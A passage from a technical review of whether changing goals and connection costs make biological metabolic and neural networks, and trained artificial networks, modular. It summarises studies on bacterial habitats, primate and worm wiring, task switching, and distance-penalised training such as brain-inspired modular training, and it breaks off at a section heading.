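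The data requirement could be the hardest to meet. With ten regions per input, a task with 20 independent variables would need more than $10^{20}$ examples, far more than any training set contains. That estimate is for a network that could learn any function equally well. Real networks probably need fewer examples because they learn simple functions more easily, but nobody has shown that the exponential growth in the number of examples disappears for tasks like language.

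## Evidence from living networks

Some biological networks are about as modular as the networks that evolved under changing goals in simulation. Kashtan and Alon measured normalised modularity (Qm) in the network that switches genes on and off in the bacterium *E. coli*, the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and the signalling pathways of human cells. Qm was between 0.54 and 0.58 in all three, compared with 0.54 for the logic circuits that evolved under a changing goal. Kashtan and Alon applied a threshold of 5 to the worm network, so its figure probably covers only the stronger connections.

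These scores don't show what made the networks modular, since changing goals, connection costs and gene duplication could each have done so. A better test is to compare species that differ in the supposed cause.

### Bacteria from constant and variable habitats

Parter, Kashtan and Alon made such a comparison in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007). A metabolic network consists of the chemical reactions in a cell. In their version, the nodes were substances and the edges were the reactions that turn one substance into another. They left out substances such as water, which occur in so many reactions that they would link almost everything.

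The idea of changing goals applies to metabolism. A bacterium has to make the amino acid histidine when its surroundings lack it, but can import it when it is available. Making histidine is thus a subgoal only at some times, and a variable habitat requires different combinations of such subgoals as conditions change.

The team sorted 117 species into six classes and ranked the classes from the most constant habitat to the most variable.

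| Class | Habitat | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate | Only in or on a host | 35 |
| Specialised | Unusual sites such as deep-sea vents | 5 |
| Aquatic | Fresh water or the sea, without a host | 4 |
| Facultative | Free-living, but often with a host | 42 |
| Multiple | Several very different habitats | 28 |
| Terrestrial | Soil | 3 |

The ranking relied on judgements about conditions such as temperature, acidity and oxygen, and how many other species share the habitat. As a check, the team counted transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, because a cell gains more from regulating its genes when conditions change. Their share of all genes increased with the habitat's ranked variability.

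To calculate Qm, the team averaged $Q_{rand}$ over 100 random networks in which each substance kept its number of edges. They estimated the maximum as

$$Q_{max} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of modules found in the real network. This is the Q of $M$ equal modules with no edges between them: all edges fall inside modules, and the share expected by chance is $M \times (1/M)^2 = 1/M$.

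Qm was lowest in obligate bacteria, higher in the specialised and aquatic classes, and highest in the other three. Its correlation with the habitat ranking was 0.63. However, the specialised, aquatic and terrestrial classes together contain only 12 species, so the result mainly reflects a difference between bacteria that depend on a host and those that can live without one.

Host-dependent bacteria also tend to have smaller metabolic networks, because they lose genes they no longer need. The team controlled for size in two ways. When they shrank every network to 60 nodes, the correlation was still 0.59. When they removed the effect of size statistically, it fell to 0.24. Habitat class alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in Qm ($0.63^2$), but for only about 6% of the variation that network size leaves unexplained. The first control may be weaker, because a large network shrunk to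 60 nodes can still differ in structure from one that was always small.

A comparison of *E. coli* with its relative *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, suggests how a constant habitat could reduce modularity. In *E. coli*, the pathways for making histidine and purines (building blocks of DNA) each produce the compound AICAR by a separate route. Both routes are useful because the cell sometimes needs only histidine or only purines. *Buchnera* supplies its host with amino acids and makes histidine all the time, so its purine pathway can rely on AICAR from the histidine pathway. The two pathways have partly merged, and many of their genes now serve both.

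### Larger samples and newer data

A 2008 study by Kreimer and colleagues supported the link between modularity and habitat. According to Lorenz and colleagues, it covered more than 300 bacterial networks and found that modularity depended on network size, environment and horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from other species. Pathogens that alternate between hosts had more modular networks than pathogens with a single host. Some bacteria in highly variable environments had small but highly modular networks, which size alone would not explain.

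*Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* (Zhou and Nakhleh, 2012) examined 1,021 species, mainly using networks whose nodes were enzymes, the proteins that drive the reactions. Modularity again increased with habitat variability, but so did the number of enzymes, and the correlation between Qm and the number of enzymes was 0.85. Normalising Q had therefore not removed the effect of network size.

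Zhou and Nakhleh then compared only species with similar numbers of enzymes. Of the 16 size groups with enough species to test, four showed a significant effect of habitat. Chance would produce about one, so habitat may have a small effect of its own, but most of the original association disappears. When they used substances as nodes, as in the 2007 study, they found no clear association.

One of their results does support environmental variability as a cause of modularity. Bacteria that can live with or without oxygen had more modular networks than bacteria that always need it, although the two groups did not differ significantly in number of enzymes.

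Incomplete data may also have contributed to the original correlation. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, reanalysed 115 of the 117 species with the same habitat classes and an updated list of reactions, and found a correlation of $-0.03$. The same procedure gave 0.31 on an older list, so the association disappeared because of the new data rather than the new procedure.

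The update had enlarged the networks by an average of 59% in substances and 69% in edges. In bacteria from variable habitats, a larger share of the new edges joined substances already in the network, and Qm fell. In host-dependent bacteria, the new edges more often came with new substances and formed new pathways. Takemoto suggests that edges between existing substances blurred the existing modules, whereas new pathways could preserve modularity or even increase it. The later data are still incomplete, but a correlation that disappears when known reactions are added is poor evidence for the hypothesis.

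Tests on other groups of organisms have also found no general link. In *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, Takemoto and Borjigin (2011) studied 45 species of archaea, single-celled organisms in a separate domain of life from bacteria. Modularity was unrelated to habitat class, but it was lower in species that grow best at high temperatures. They point out that the lack of a relationship with habitat does not contradict the bacterial result, because the habitats of these archaea varied little. Only four species lived in multiple habitats.

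*Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity* (Takemoto, 2015) extended the test to 11 species of fly and 14 mammals, measuring habitat variability by the range of climates in which each species lives. Modularity did not correlate positively with habitat variability in networks of substances. In networks of enzymes it did so only in flies, and only with a version of Q that ignores the direction of reactions. Even there, the share of duplicated genes explained modularity better than habitat did. The samples were small and the networks closely similar, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A range of climates is also a poor measure of changing metabolic goals, especially for mammals, which keep their body temperature nearly constant.

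### What a link with habitat could mean

Even a reliable correlation would not show that variable habitats cause modularity. Zhou and Nakhleh point out that the cause could run the other way, because modular species may adapt more easily and so spread into a wider range of habitats. The simulations avoid this problem because the researcher decides which populations face a changing goal.

Common ancestry is another difficulty, because ten related parasites that inherited a small, non-modular network from one ancestor are closer to one observation than to ten. The 2007 study found only a weak correlation (0.1) between how closely two species were related and how similar their modularity was. But Zhou and Nakhleh found low modularity in whole groups of related bacteria with few enzymes. In the fly and mammal study, Takemoto corrected for ancestry by comparing changes along the branches of the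 family tree, and one weak positive correlation in mammals disappeared.

The habitat classes also measure how much conditions vary, not whether they vary modularly. In the simulations, goals that changed without sharing subgoals did not produce modules. Soil temperature and moisture could vary widely without requiring new combinations of the same metabolic tasks. The failure to find a correlation therefore does not refute the hypothesis of modularly varying goals either.

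Comparing parts of the same organism avoids some of these problems. Energy metabolism, which bacteria need in every environment, is less modular than the parts of the metabolic network that make amino acids, vitamins and other products. Lorenz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in three bacterial networks that respond to stress. The network that steers the cell in response to its surroundings was more modular than the one that controls spore formation, and the one that controls DNA uptake was not significantly modular. Both patterns fit the hypothesis, but the networks also differ in function and presumably in much else, and the stress-response comparison includes only three networks.

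A species can also need several abilities without its goal changing over evolutionary time. Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, asked whether modularity could be a by-product of having to survive in several chemical environments. They defined a module by function, as a set of reactions whose rates are fully coupled, and found that this versatility promotes modularity. Their explanation is close to the specialisation model of Espinosa-Soto and Wagner.

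The structural modules in these surveys may not match metabolic functions. The 2007 study found that most modules in bacteria from variable habitats had one main function. In *E. coli*, however, Zhou and Nakhleh found that modules did not match known pathways one to one, and that most pathways were split across several modules. A pathway is often a chain of reactions, whereas Q is used to find dense clusters.

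### Wiring in nervous systems

The most relevant evidence on connection costs comes from nervous systems. *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* (Kaiser and Hilgetag, 2006) examined 2,402 connections among 95 areas of the macaque cortex and 2,105 connections among 277 neurons of *C. elegans*. Most connections were short, as expected if connection costs rise with length. But more than 10% of the macaque connections joined areas over 40 mm apart, when the greatest possible distance was 69 mm, and some of the worm's connections were almost as long as its body.

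A nervous system can save wiring by connecting only nearby parts, or by placing connected parts close together. Earlier studies reported that parts were placed optimally, so that any rearrangement would require more wiring. Those studies covered fewer parts, such as 11 areas of the macaque's prefrontal cortex, and judged distance by whether parts were adjacent.

Kaiser and Hilgetag kept every connection and tried to reduce the wiring by repeatedly swapping the positions of parts. They found arrangements that needed 32% less wiring in the macaque and 48% less in the worm. Swapping a large area of cortex with a small one would also displace neighbouring areas, so they repeated the macaque search with swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, and still found an arrangement that needed 12.5% less wiring.

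*Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (Hayward, Huo and colleagues, 2023) applied the same test to brain scans of 280 people. Each person's connectome, a map of the connections in the nervous system, had 82 regions. Rearranging the regions reduced the wiring in every brain, by an average of 21.6%, or 3.4% when only regions of similar volume could swap places.

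Real layouts are nevertheless fairly economical. Swapping two areas shortened the macaque's wiring in only 29% of all possible swaps, and swapping two neurons shortened the worm's in only 19%. On a scale from 0 for the shortest total wiring found to 1 for the longest, the human brains averaged 0.45. Random placements averaged 0.52 in the macaque and 0.69 in the worm, so a random human layout would not necessarily score 0.5. The human score therefore suggests some economy, but not how much.

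Changing the connections can reduce the wiring much more. Kaiser and Hilgetag left the parts in place and kept the number of connections the same, but joined neighbouring parts first. This reduced the wiring by up to 90%. The parts also formed tighter groups. The chance that two parts connected to the same third part were also connected to each other rose from 64% to 77% in the macaque and from 17% to 43% in the worm. These results agree with the simulations in which a connection cost produced modules.

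The disadvantage was that signals had to pass through more intermediate parts. Kaiser and Hilgetag conclude that nervous systems balance the amount of wiring against the number of processing steps. The real networks needed almost as few steps as possible, but so did randomly wired networks, so this alone does not indicate selection for fast communication. Long connections do provide shortcuts, whether or not evolution kept them for that reason.

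Hayward and colleagues propose another benefit, which is that synchrony between regions varies more over time. This variation may help a brain switch between tasks. They measured it by simulating each brain as a set of coupled oscillators. When the oscillators ran at 60 cycles per second, the variation was lower in the rearranged version for 78% of the people. Nobody can check the rearranged model against a real brain, so the benefit remains hypothetical.

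The connection-cost hypothesis does not require nervous systems to have minimal wiring, since performance mattered more than cost in the retina simulations too. But evidence that nervous systems save wiring does not show that saving wiring made them modular. To test that, researchers would have to compare nervous systems that face different wiring costs but similar demands on performance.

### Connection costs where there are no wires

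Gene and metabolic networks have no wires, and their molecules can often reach one another by diffusion, so a cost on connection length has no obvious equivalent. A cost on the number of connections is easier to interpret, because a cell uses resources to make enzymes and transcription factors. However, it spends them on each protein, not on each connection. An enzyme that drives several reactions adds several edges, and a transcription factor can regulate many genes.

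Saving proteins can reduce modularity. *Buchnera* merges its histidine and purine pathways, which takes fewer enzymes than keeping them separate. In some of the simulated logic circuits, the modular design similarly needed one more gate than the non-modular one. A penalty on the number of parts favours sharing them between tasks, unlike a connection cost, which favours keeping the tasks apart.

The *E. coli* gene network also had nearly the same Qm as the worm's nervous system, although only the nervous system has a connection cost that increases with length. Such a cost is therefore unlikely to be necessary for this degree of modularity, but it could still be one of the causes in nervous systems.

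## Gradient training with changing tasks

A genetic algorithm can favour networks that adapt quickly, because their descendants take over after each change of goal. Gradient descent has no population to select from, and each step lowers the current loss regardless of the next goal. Changing goals may therefore have a weaker effect on modularity in ordinary training than in simulated evolution. The solvable matrix model suggests there would be some effect, since its equation also describes gradient descent, but the model has only one linear layer.

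Only two sets of experiments seem to have switched the goal of an ordinary network during gradient training and then measured how modular it became. One was an informal test that a reader posted in an online discussion, and the other used small image classifiers. More research covers networks designed to handle switches and networks that learn many tasks at once, but it is less direct evidence of whether switching goals makes an ordinary network modular.

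### Goals drawn at random

To prevent networks from becoming tuned to one particular switch between goals, the AI Safety Camp team proposed randomly sampled modularly varying goals, drawn from a set so large that no goal comes up twice. Because every switch is new, a network cannot be tuned to it in advance, and only its solutions to the shared subgoals should remain useful.

The team suggested a task with two handwritten digits, $x$ and $y$, side by side in one image. The network has to output $ax + by$, where $a$ and $b$ change from time to time. It does not receive $a$ and $b$ as inputs, so it can learn about them only through the loss. If one unit represents the value of $x$ and another represents the value of $y$, the network can adapt to a new goal by changing two weights.

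However, a network with one unit for $x + y$ and another for $x - y$ can adapt just as easily, because

$$ax + by = \frac{a+b}{2}(x+y) + \frac{a-b}{2}(x-y)$$

Weighted sums therefore favour networks that represent both digits, but they don't favour representing them in separate units. Goals that apply a different nonlinear function to each digit would be a better test, because each function depends on only one digit.

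The reader tried the weighted sums in a small experiment. One group of networks learned $x + y$ for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. The other group learned $ax + by$, where $a$ and $b$ were random non-zero whole numbers between $-8$ and 8 that changed every ten epochs. Both were 1 for the last ten epochs, so the two groups finished on the same goal.

To measure cross-talk between the two halves, the reader kept one digit fixed, replaced the other at random, and compared the network's activities before and after, $v$ and $w$:

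$$\frac{\lVert v - w \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}}$$

A lower value means that less of the activity depends on the digit that changed. The average was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals, over about four runs each. The spread was about 0.02 with the fixed goal and 0.05 with changing goals, so the difference is probably real.

It is much less clear that the difference reflects modularity, and the reader was also unhappy with the measure. Rotating a layer's activity vectors changes neither their lengths nor the distances between them, so two units that carry $x$ and $y$ separately get the same score as two units that carry $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$. The score also falls if every unit becomes more active by the same amount. For the activities $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ it is 1.41, but adding 1 to every activity reduces it to 0.63, even though each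 unit's responses to different digits still differ by the same amount. Changing goals could plausibly cause such a shift, because the weighted sums can be as large as 144, while the plain sum never exceeds 18.

The experiment also had no control in which the goals changed without sharing subgoals. In one or two runs, a network with changing goals failed to learn at all, and the average of 0.55 excludes those runs. The test suggests that changing goals affect what a network learns, but not that they produce modules.

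### Switching goals in an image classifier

In *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chen and Murata (2020) used a more realistic task. They trained a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, on 50,000 colour photographs from ten categories. The goal alternated every epoch between recognising airplanes and recognising trucks. To calculate Q, they treated the network's channels as nodes and derived the strength of each edge from the variance of the weights in the filter joining its two channels.

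| Network | Q |
|---|---|
| Untrained (average of ten) | 0.142 |
| Fixed goal | 0.187 |
| Fixed goal, with weight shrinkage | 0.200 |
| Switching goals, with weight shrinkage | 0.204 |

The runs with switching goals also repeatedly multiplied the filter weights by 0.99, a mild connection cost. Shrinking the weights without switching goals produced about three quarters of the increase over the fixed goal, so switching added less than 0.005. The figures for trained networks appear to come from single runs, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

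Another problem is that the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent, was 0.1 with switching goals and 0.07 with the fixed goal. In a later experiment in the same study, a fixed-goal network trained at a rate of 0.01 had a Q of 0.234, higher than any network in the table. The learning rate may matter more than whether the goal changes.

Q was also higher with switching than without it when the networks learned to recognise birds (0.220 against 0.186) and on a second set of photographs (0.219 against 0.198). Q tended to rise as the number of goals increased from two to eight. Networks trained with switching goals learned to recognise cats, a new category, faster than the fixed-goal network did.

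Even if these increases in Q are real, they are weak evidence of what the parts of the networks do. Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation in their two-module network at a Q of 0.4. The goals also do not vary modularly in the original sense. Airplanes and trucks share visual features such as edges and curves, but recognising them does not divide into known subgoals, so there was no expected set of modules to look for.

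### Long blocks and fast gates

The gated linear network of Sandbrink and colleagues is the clearest case of task switching that produces modules under gradient descent. Its weight matrices specialise in different tasks only if their gates are fast, positive and bounded. These constraints allow a small difference between the matrices to grow, but they do not reward specialisation directly, since two gates fixed at 0.5 satisfy them equally well.

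Block length, the time spent on one task before switching, determines how fast the network specialises. Sandbrink and colleagues kept total training time constant and found more specialisation with longer blocks. This is surprising, because one might expect an equally long block of the other task to undo what the network had learned.

With very short blocks, that is what happens. The gates start out equal, so both matrices move toward task A and then move back by the same amount during task B. In a longer block, the gate of the matrix that is slightly better at task A has time to open further. That matrix then learns more from the rest of the block, which increases its lead. Early in training, the gain from a pair of blocks is proportional to the square of the block length $\tau_B$. A total training time $t$ contains $t/(2\tau_B)$ pairs, so

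$$\text{total gain} \propto \tau_B^2 \times \frac{t}{2\tau_B} = \frac{\tau_B\, t}{2}$$

Doubling the block length thus doubles the gain for the same amount of training. This estimate holds only while blocks are short compared with the gates' response time.

By contrast, fast switching produced the most modularity in the retina simulations of Clune and colleagues. The difference makes sense because the modules have different uses. In the simulations, evolution had to rewire the network after each switch, so frequent switches strengthened selection for easy rewiring. The gated network stores a solution for each task and selects one with its gates, so it needs enough time within a block to strengthen the right one.

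Large networks may meet one of the conditions, that gates learn faster than weights, without special settings. A gate's gradient adds up contributions from every dimension of the task, whereas the gradient for each component of a weight matrix does not. On tasks with many dimensions, the gates therefore learn faster even at the same learning rate. But when the network had four matrices and only two tasks, switching between the tasks still left each one spread over several matrices unless the researchers also penalised large weights.

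The stored solutions were useful for new tasks. After learning tasks A, B and C in blocks, the network quickly learned their sums, such as A + B, by opening two gates. A version without the constraints on its gates learned the sums much more slowly.

Sandbrink and colleagues also added gates to a convolutional network that had already learned to classify handwritten digits. They then alternated between the usual labels and a rearranged set, in which even digits had the labels 0 to 4 and odd digits 5 to 9. After the first few switches, the gated network recovered its accuracy quickly, while the original network had to keep relearning the labels. This extends the result to a nonlinear network, but only for a layer with built-in gates on top of features learned earlier.

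### One network, many cognitive tasks

Other researchers have trained one network on many tasks in random order, telling it which task is current. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues did this with recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into the network at the next time step. The tasks resembled those neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction or comparing two stimuli. Some networks developed groups of units that were active mainly during particular tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work in discussing whether training for performance can produce modules in networks that lack a brain's energy limits.

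The result depended on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its activity. Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with eleven tasks and 256 units. One version used softplus, whose output is always positive, and the other used tanh, whose output lies between $-1$ and 1. Both versions learned every task to more than 95% accuracy.

For each unit $i$ and each pair of tasks, the researchers compared how much the unit's activity varied during task A and task B:

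$$\text{FTV}_i = \frac{\text{Var}_A - \text{Var}_B}{\text{Var}_A + \text{Var}_B}$$

The value is 1 for a unit that varies only during task A, $-1$ for one that varies only during task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. The main pair of tasks was responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, which share no computation. With softplus, 74% of units had a value above 0.5 or below $-0.5$, compared with 30% with tanh.

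The researchers then removed parts of each network and measured the loss of accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. For example, if removing part A lowers accuracy on task A by 60 percentage points and on task B by 5, while removing part B lowers accuracy on task B by 50 points and on task A by 10, the score is $0.50 - 0.10 = 0.40$.

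| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions of activity at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions of activity at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks depended on largely separate directions in the units' joint activity, although neither task had its own set of units. Removing a direction means subtracting a particular pattern of activity from all the units at every time step.

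A flexible enough search might find such directions in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on networks that had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The directions they found had an average score of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random directions with the same amount of distortion and 0.01 for directions fitted to shuffled answers. The separation therefore seems to be a property of the trained networks.

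Tasks that shared a computation did not separate. Comparing two stimuli and comparing them after a delay gave a score of at most 0.05 with softplus and 0 with tanh. The networks could still have modules for subtasks, because if both tasks use the same comparison module, removing it harms both and the score stays near zero. Modularly varying goals should produce shared modules of this kind, but finding them would require a different test, such as checking whether removing one part harms every task that needs a given subtask and no other tasks.

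The experiment also cannot show that task variety caused the separation, because both versions learned the same eleven tasks. Variety was evidently not enough to produce modules made of units, since the tanh network had none. The softplus result partly fits the energy-cost theory, in which units that cannot have negative activity tend to represent variables separately.

### Shuffled minibatches

In ordinary training, the loss already changes slightly from step to step, because each gradient step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data. If the data contain many tasks, consecutive minibatches may emphasise different ones.

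To a first approximation, this variation averages out. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses for tasks A and B. After one step on each task, averaged over the two possible orders, the change in the weights is approximately

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The first term equals a single step on both tasks together. Only the second term comes from alternating between the tasks, and it is usually small because it contains the square of the step size $\eta$. It moves the weights toward places where the two gradients agree, so that a step for one task also helps the other.

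This could reduce interference between tasks, but it does not specifically favour modules. The product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative when progress on one task harms the other, so the term can push a network whose tasks interfere toward separation. But the product is zero when the tasks use separate weights and positive when they share weights that help both, so the term favours this kind of sharing over separation.

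Successive minibatches usually contain different examples, but the goal stays the same. Each example keeps its correct output, and one network can fit all the examples. In the circuit and retina simulations, switching the goal changed the correct output for many of the same inputs. Training on shuffled examples from a fixed dataset therefore resembles training on a fixed goal more than on a changing one.

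In experiments with joint training, too, any push toward modules is weak. Shi and colleagues trained networks on five arithmetic rules at once and used a score that rises when the important weights serve fewer rules. Without a penalty on the weights, the median score was between 0.28 and 0.38 in the three hidden layers, compared with 0.88 in the deepest layer with a penalty. Qian and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks became more modular as they learned several tasks, but also observe that gradient descent tends to miss modular solutions even when a task is modular.

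The variety of tasks can still affect how well a network recombines what it has learned. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) built nine tasks by pairing three sensory cues, such as colour or shape, with three motor cues, such as which finger to use. They trained networks on shuffled trials from either three or six of the tasks, then tested them on three combinations not used in training. An ordinary network scored about 24% after training on three tasks and 49% after training on six. Networks with a separate stream that used the cues to select information reached 66 to 95% after training on six. These scores don't measure modularity, but they suggest that variety helps most when the architecture can make use of it.

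### Forgetting and slow switching

Longer blocks strengthen the effects of alternating between tasks, but they also cause catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues later trained their networks on the new combinations, then tested them on the old ones. In a smaller version with four tasks, the ordinary network's accuracy on the first two fell from nearly 100% to 68%, compared with 88.5% for a network with gates.

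Forgetting makes experiments with slow switching hard to interpret. If a network has no modules at the end of a block, modules may never have formed, or training on the last goal may have erased them. The digit-pair test has this problem because its final ten epochs used a fixed sum. This ending made the comparison between the groups fairer, but it also gave any modules time to decay.

Fast relearning is also ambiguous evidence of modularity. Chen and Murata, in *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, trained image classifiers on two to ten goals, in blocks of 1 to 100 epochs, and measured how quickly the networks relearned to recognise airplanes. Relearning was slower with more than six goals in 100-epoch blocks. Training stopped at the end of the first complete round of goals after epoch 600, so these networks trained on each goal only once. The slower relearning may therefore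 come from the lack of repetition, or from the long time since the network last trained on the airplane goal, rather than from a loss of modules.

Networks that relearn quickly don't necessarily have modules, since they may have retained useful weights from earlier training blocks. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to measure modularity several times within each block and include a control network trained on the same data in shuffled order. It would also need goals with known subgoals, to check whether removing a module stops the network from achieving the corresponding subgoal. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with an ordinary network.

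## Gradient training with a penalty on connections

A penalty on connections suits gradient descent better than a changing goal does. The penalty is part of the loss, so every training step weakens connections that contribute too little to accuracy. Researchers have tried such penalties in small networks that fit formulas, classify images, move through grid worlds and perform memory tasks. Most of these experiments give each unit a position and penalize long connections more than short ones.

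### Early experiments

The idea is two decades older than the evolutionary work of Clune and colleagues. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992), Jacobs and Jordan started from evidence that newborn brains may be less clearly modular than adult ones, and asked how modules could form during development. Networks they trained with a bias toward short connections developed modular architectures.

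*Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) tested whether modules would appear without such a bias, simply because they make learning easier. Each input was one of nine shapes at one of nine positions on a five-by-five retina, and the network had to output both the shape and the position. A genetic algorithm chose how many of the 18 hidden units served the shape outputs, the position outputs or both, and gradient descent set the weights during each network's lifetime.

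The outcome depended on the loss function. With squared error, almost no shared hidden units remained, so each task had its own module. With cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability, evolution produced completely non-modular networks, and these learned better than the modular ones.

One possible reason is that the two losses correct errors differently. For an output $y$ between 0 and 1 with target $t$, the error signals at the output unit are

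$$\text{squared error: } (y - t)\,y\,(1 - y) \qquad \text{cross-entropy: } y - t$$

If $y = 0.99$ and $t = 0$, the error signal is about 0.01 with squared error and 0.99 with cross-entropy. When learning one task pushes an output for the other task to the wrong extreme, that output recovers slowly with squared error, so it helps to keep the hidden units for the two tasks separate.

With 36 hidden units, cross-entropy again gave non-modular networks. Squared error sometimes gave modules, but a different random seed could change the result. In Bullinaria's later work, *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* similarly reports that non-modular architectures are often the most efficient, and *The Importance of Neurophysiological Constraints for Modelling the Emergence of Modularity* stresses the need to build known physical constraints into such simulations. Modern classifiers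 and language models usually train with cross-entropy, so if these results carry over, easier learning alone will not make them modular.

### Brain-inspired modular training

Several current methods build on brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). The method places every unit in a plane, with each layer in its own row, and adds a distance-weighted penalty to the loss:

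$$L = L_{pred} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|, \qquad d_{ij} = A\,|x_i - x_j| + y_*$$

Here $L_{pred}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and the sum covers all connections between neighbouring layers. Horizontal positions $x$ run from 0 to 1, and $y_*$ is the gap between rows. If $A = 0$, the penalty becomes an ordinary penalty on absolute weights. In the experiments with formulas, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1, so a connection across the full width was penalized 21 times as heavily as a vertical one of the same strength.

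To see what distance adds, suppose that neighbouring units are 0.1 apart and that a unit sends a total weight of 1 to the next layer. Sending all of it straight ahead costs 0.1. Spreading it evenly over the five nearest units costs

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5}{5} = 0.34$$

A plain absolute-weight penalty treats connections to nearby and distant partners the same. If the penalty also increases with distance, each additional partner adds more to it than the last, so units tend to keep a few partners close by. Neighbouring units then tend to have the same partners, and this produces groups.

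Gradient descent can change the weights but not the units' positions. If two units that work together start at opposite ends of their rows, the penalty weakens the useful connection between them. Moving their computation to better-placed units through small weight changes would usually disrupt the computation partway through.

The method therefore also swaps units. Every 200 steps in these experiments, the program ranked the units in each layer by the total strength of their connections. For each of the few top-ranked units, it tested swapping that unit with every other unit in the layer and made the swap that lowered the penalty most. Units keep their connections when they move, so a swap does not change the network's outputs. The program could also swap inputs and outputs, unless the researchers prevented it.

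### Sparse but not modular

Liu and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on a task with four inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_1 x_4 + x_2 x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_1 x_4 - x_2 x_3$$

An efficient network would compute each product once and then add and subtract the results. The full method produced a network with two parallel modules. A plain absolute-weight penalty produced a fairly sparse network that was not modular and had more connections than it needed. The full method had a slightly higher test error than training without a penalty, but a lower one than the plain penalty.

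The researchers judged modularity by eye from a drawing of one network per method, which can mislead. When they added swapping to the plain penalty, they found the drawing easier to read. But swapping only rearranges the units, so without distance in the penalty it should leave the pattern of connections essentially unchanged. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a tidier picture. The researchers also ran a more objective test, in which they deleted the weakest parameters step by step. The networks with a distance-weighted penalty, with or without swapping, kept a low error with fewer parameters than the network with the plain penalty.

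The method also found the expected parts of several other formulas. In one task, the first output depended only on $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the second only on $x_1$ and $x_3$, and the network split into two separate halves. In another, the targets were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. One layer of the network had only three active units, one for each square, and outputs that needed the same square shared its unit.

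The penalty had a modest cost on most tasks:

| Task | Measure | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas that share squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Inferring a slope from an example (small transformer) | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Separating two interlocking crescents | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
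| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Some of these increases in error are large in relative terms. The loss rose about elevenfold on the distance formula, and the number of misclassified digits rose by a third. The losses on the formulas were still small enough for the networks to predict well.

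A sparse network can also look easier to explain than it is. On the permutation task, only nine of the units that represent each permutation stayed active, which matches the nine entries of the three-by-three matrices that mathematicians use to represent these permutations. But when Liu and colleagues tried to convert the matrices into the network's representation with a linear formula, the fit was poor, so the network was not simply using those matrices. One unit did encode whether a permutation was odd or even.

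### Modules that vote

In the modular-addition task, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each number enters as a list of 32 learned values, which pass through two hidden layers. After training, the network resembled a tree with three root modules, A, B and C. In two of them the numbers lay on a circle, and in the third they formed a bow tie in three dimensions.

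Liu and colleagues then removed one module at a time:

| Module removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A | 15.25% |
| B | 29.33% |
| C | 33.67% |

They compare this to majority voting, in which several voters correct one another's errors. The comparison is only partly apt. If each module usually produced the right answer by itself, the other two should still do well when one is removed. But removing one lowered accuracy to 34% or less, still far above the 1.7% expected from guessing.

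A better description is that the modules add up scores. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on this task use trigonometric identities. A module that places the numbers on a circle could give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{59}\right)$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The right answer scores 1, but the two closest rivals score 0.994, so a small error can change the winner. A module with a different $k$ has different close rivals, and the right answer stands out more clearly once the scores are added. This would explain why the network needs every module even though each one works on the whole problem.

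These modules therefore don't handle separate subtasks like the left and right halves of the retina task, which limits what an overseer could learn by isolating one. The task doesn't fix the number of modules either, since networks with different random seeds had different numbers. The number was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues take as support for the voting account. Even random changes of about one millionth to the starting weights noticeably altered the later layers, though the modules stayed in mostly the same positions.

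### A test with automated circuit discovery

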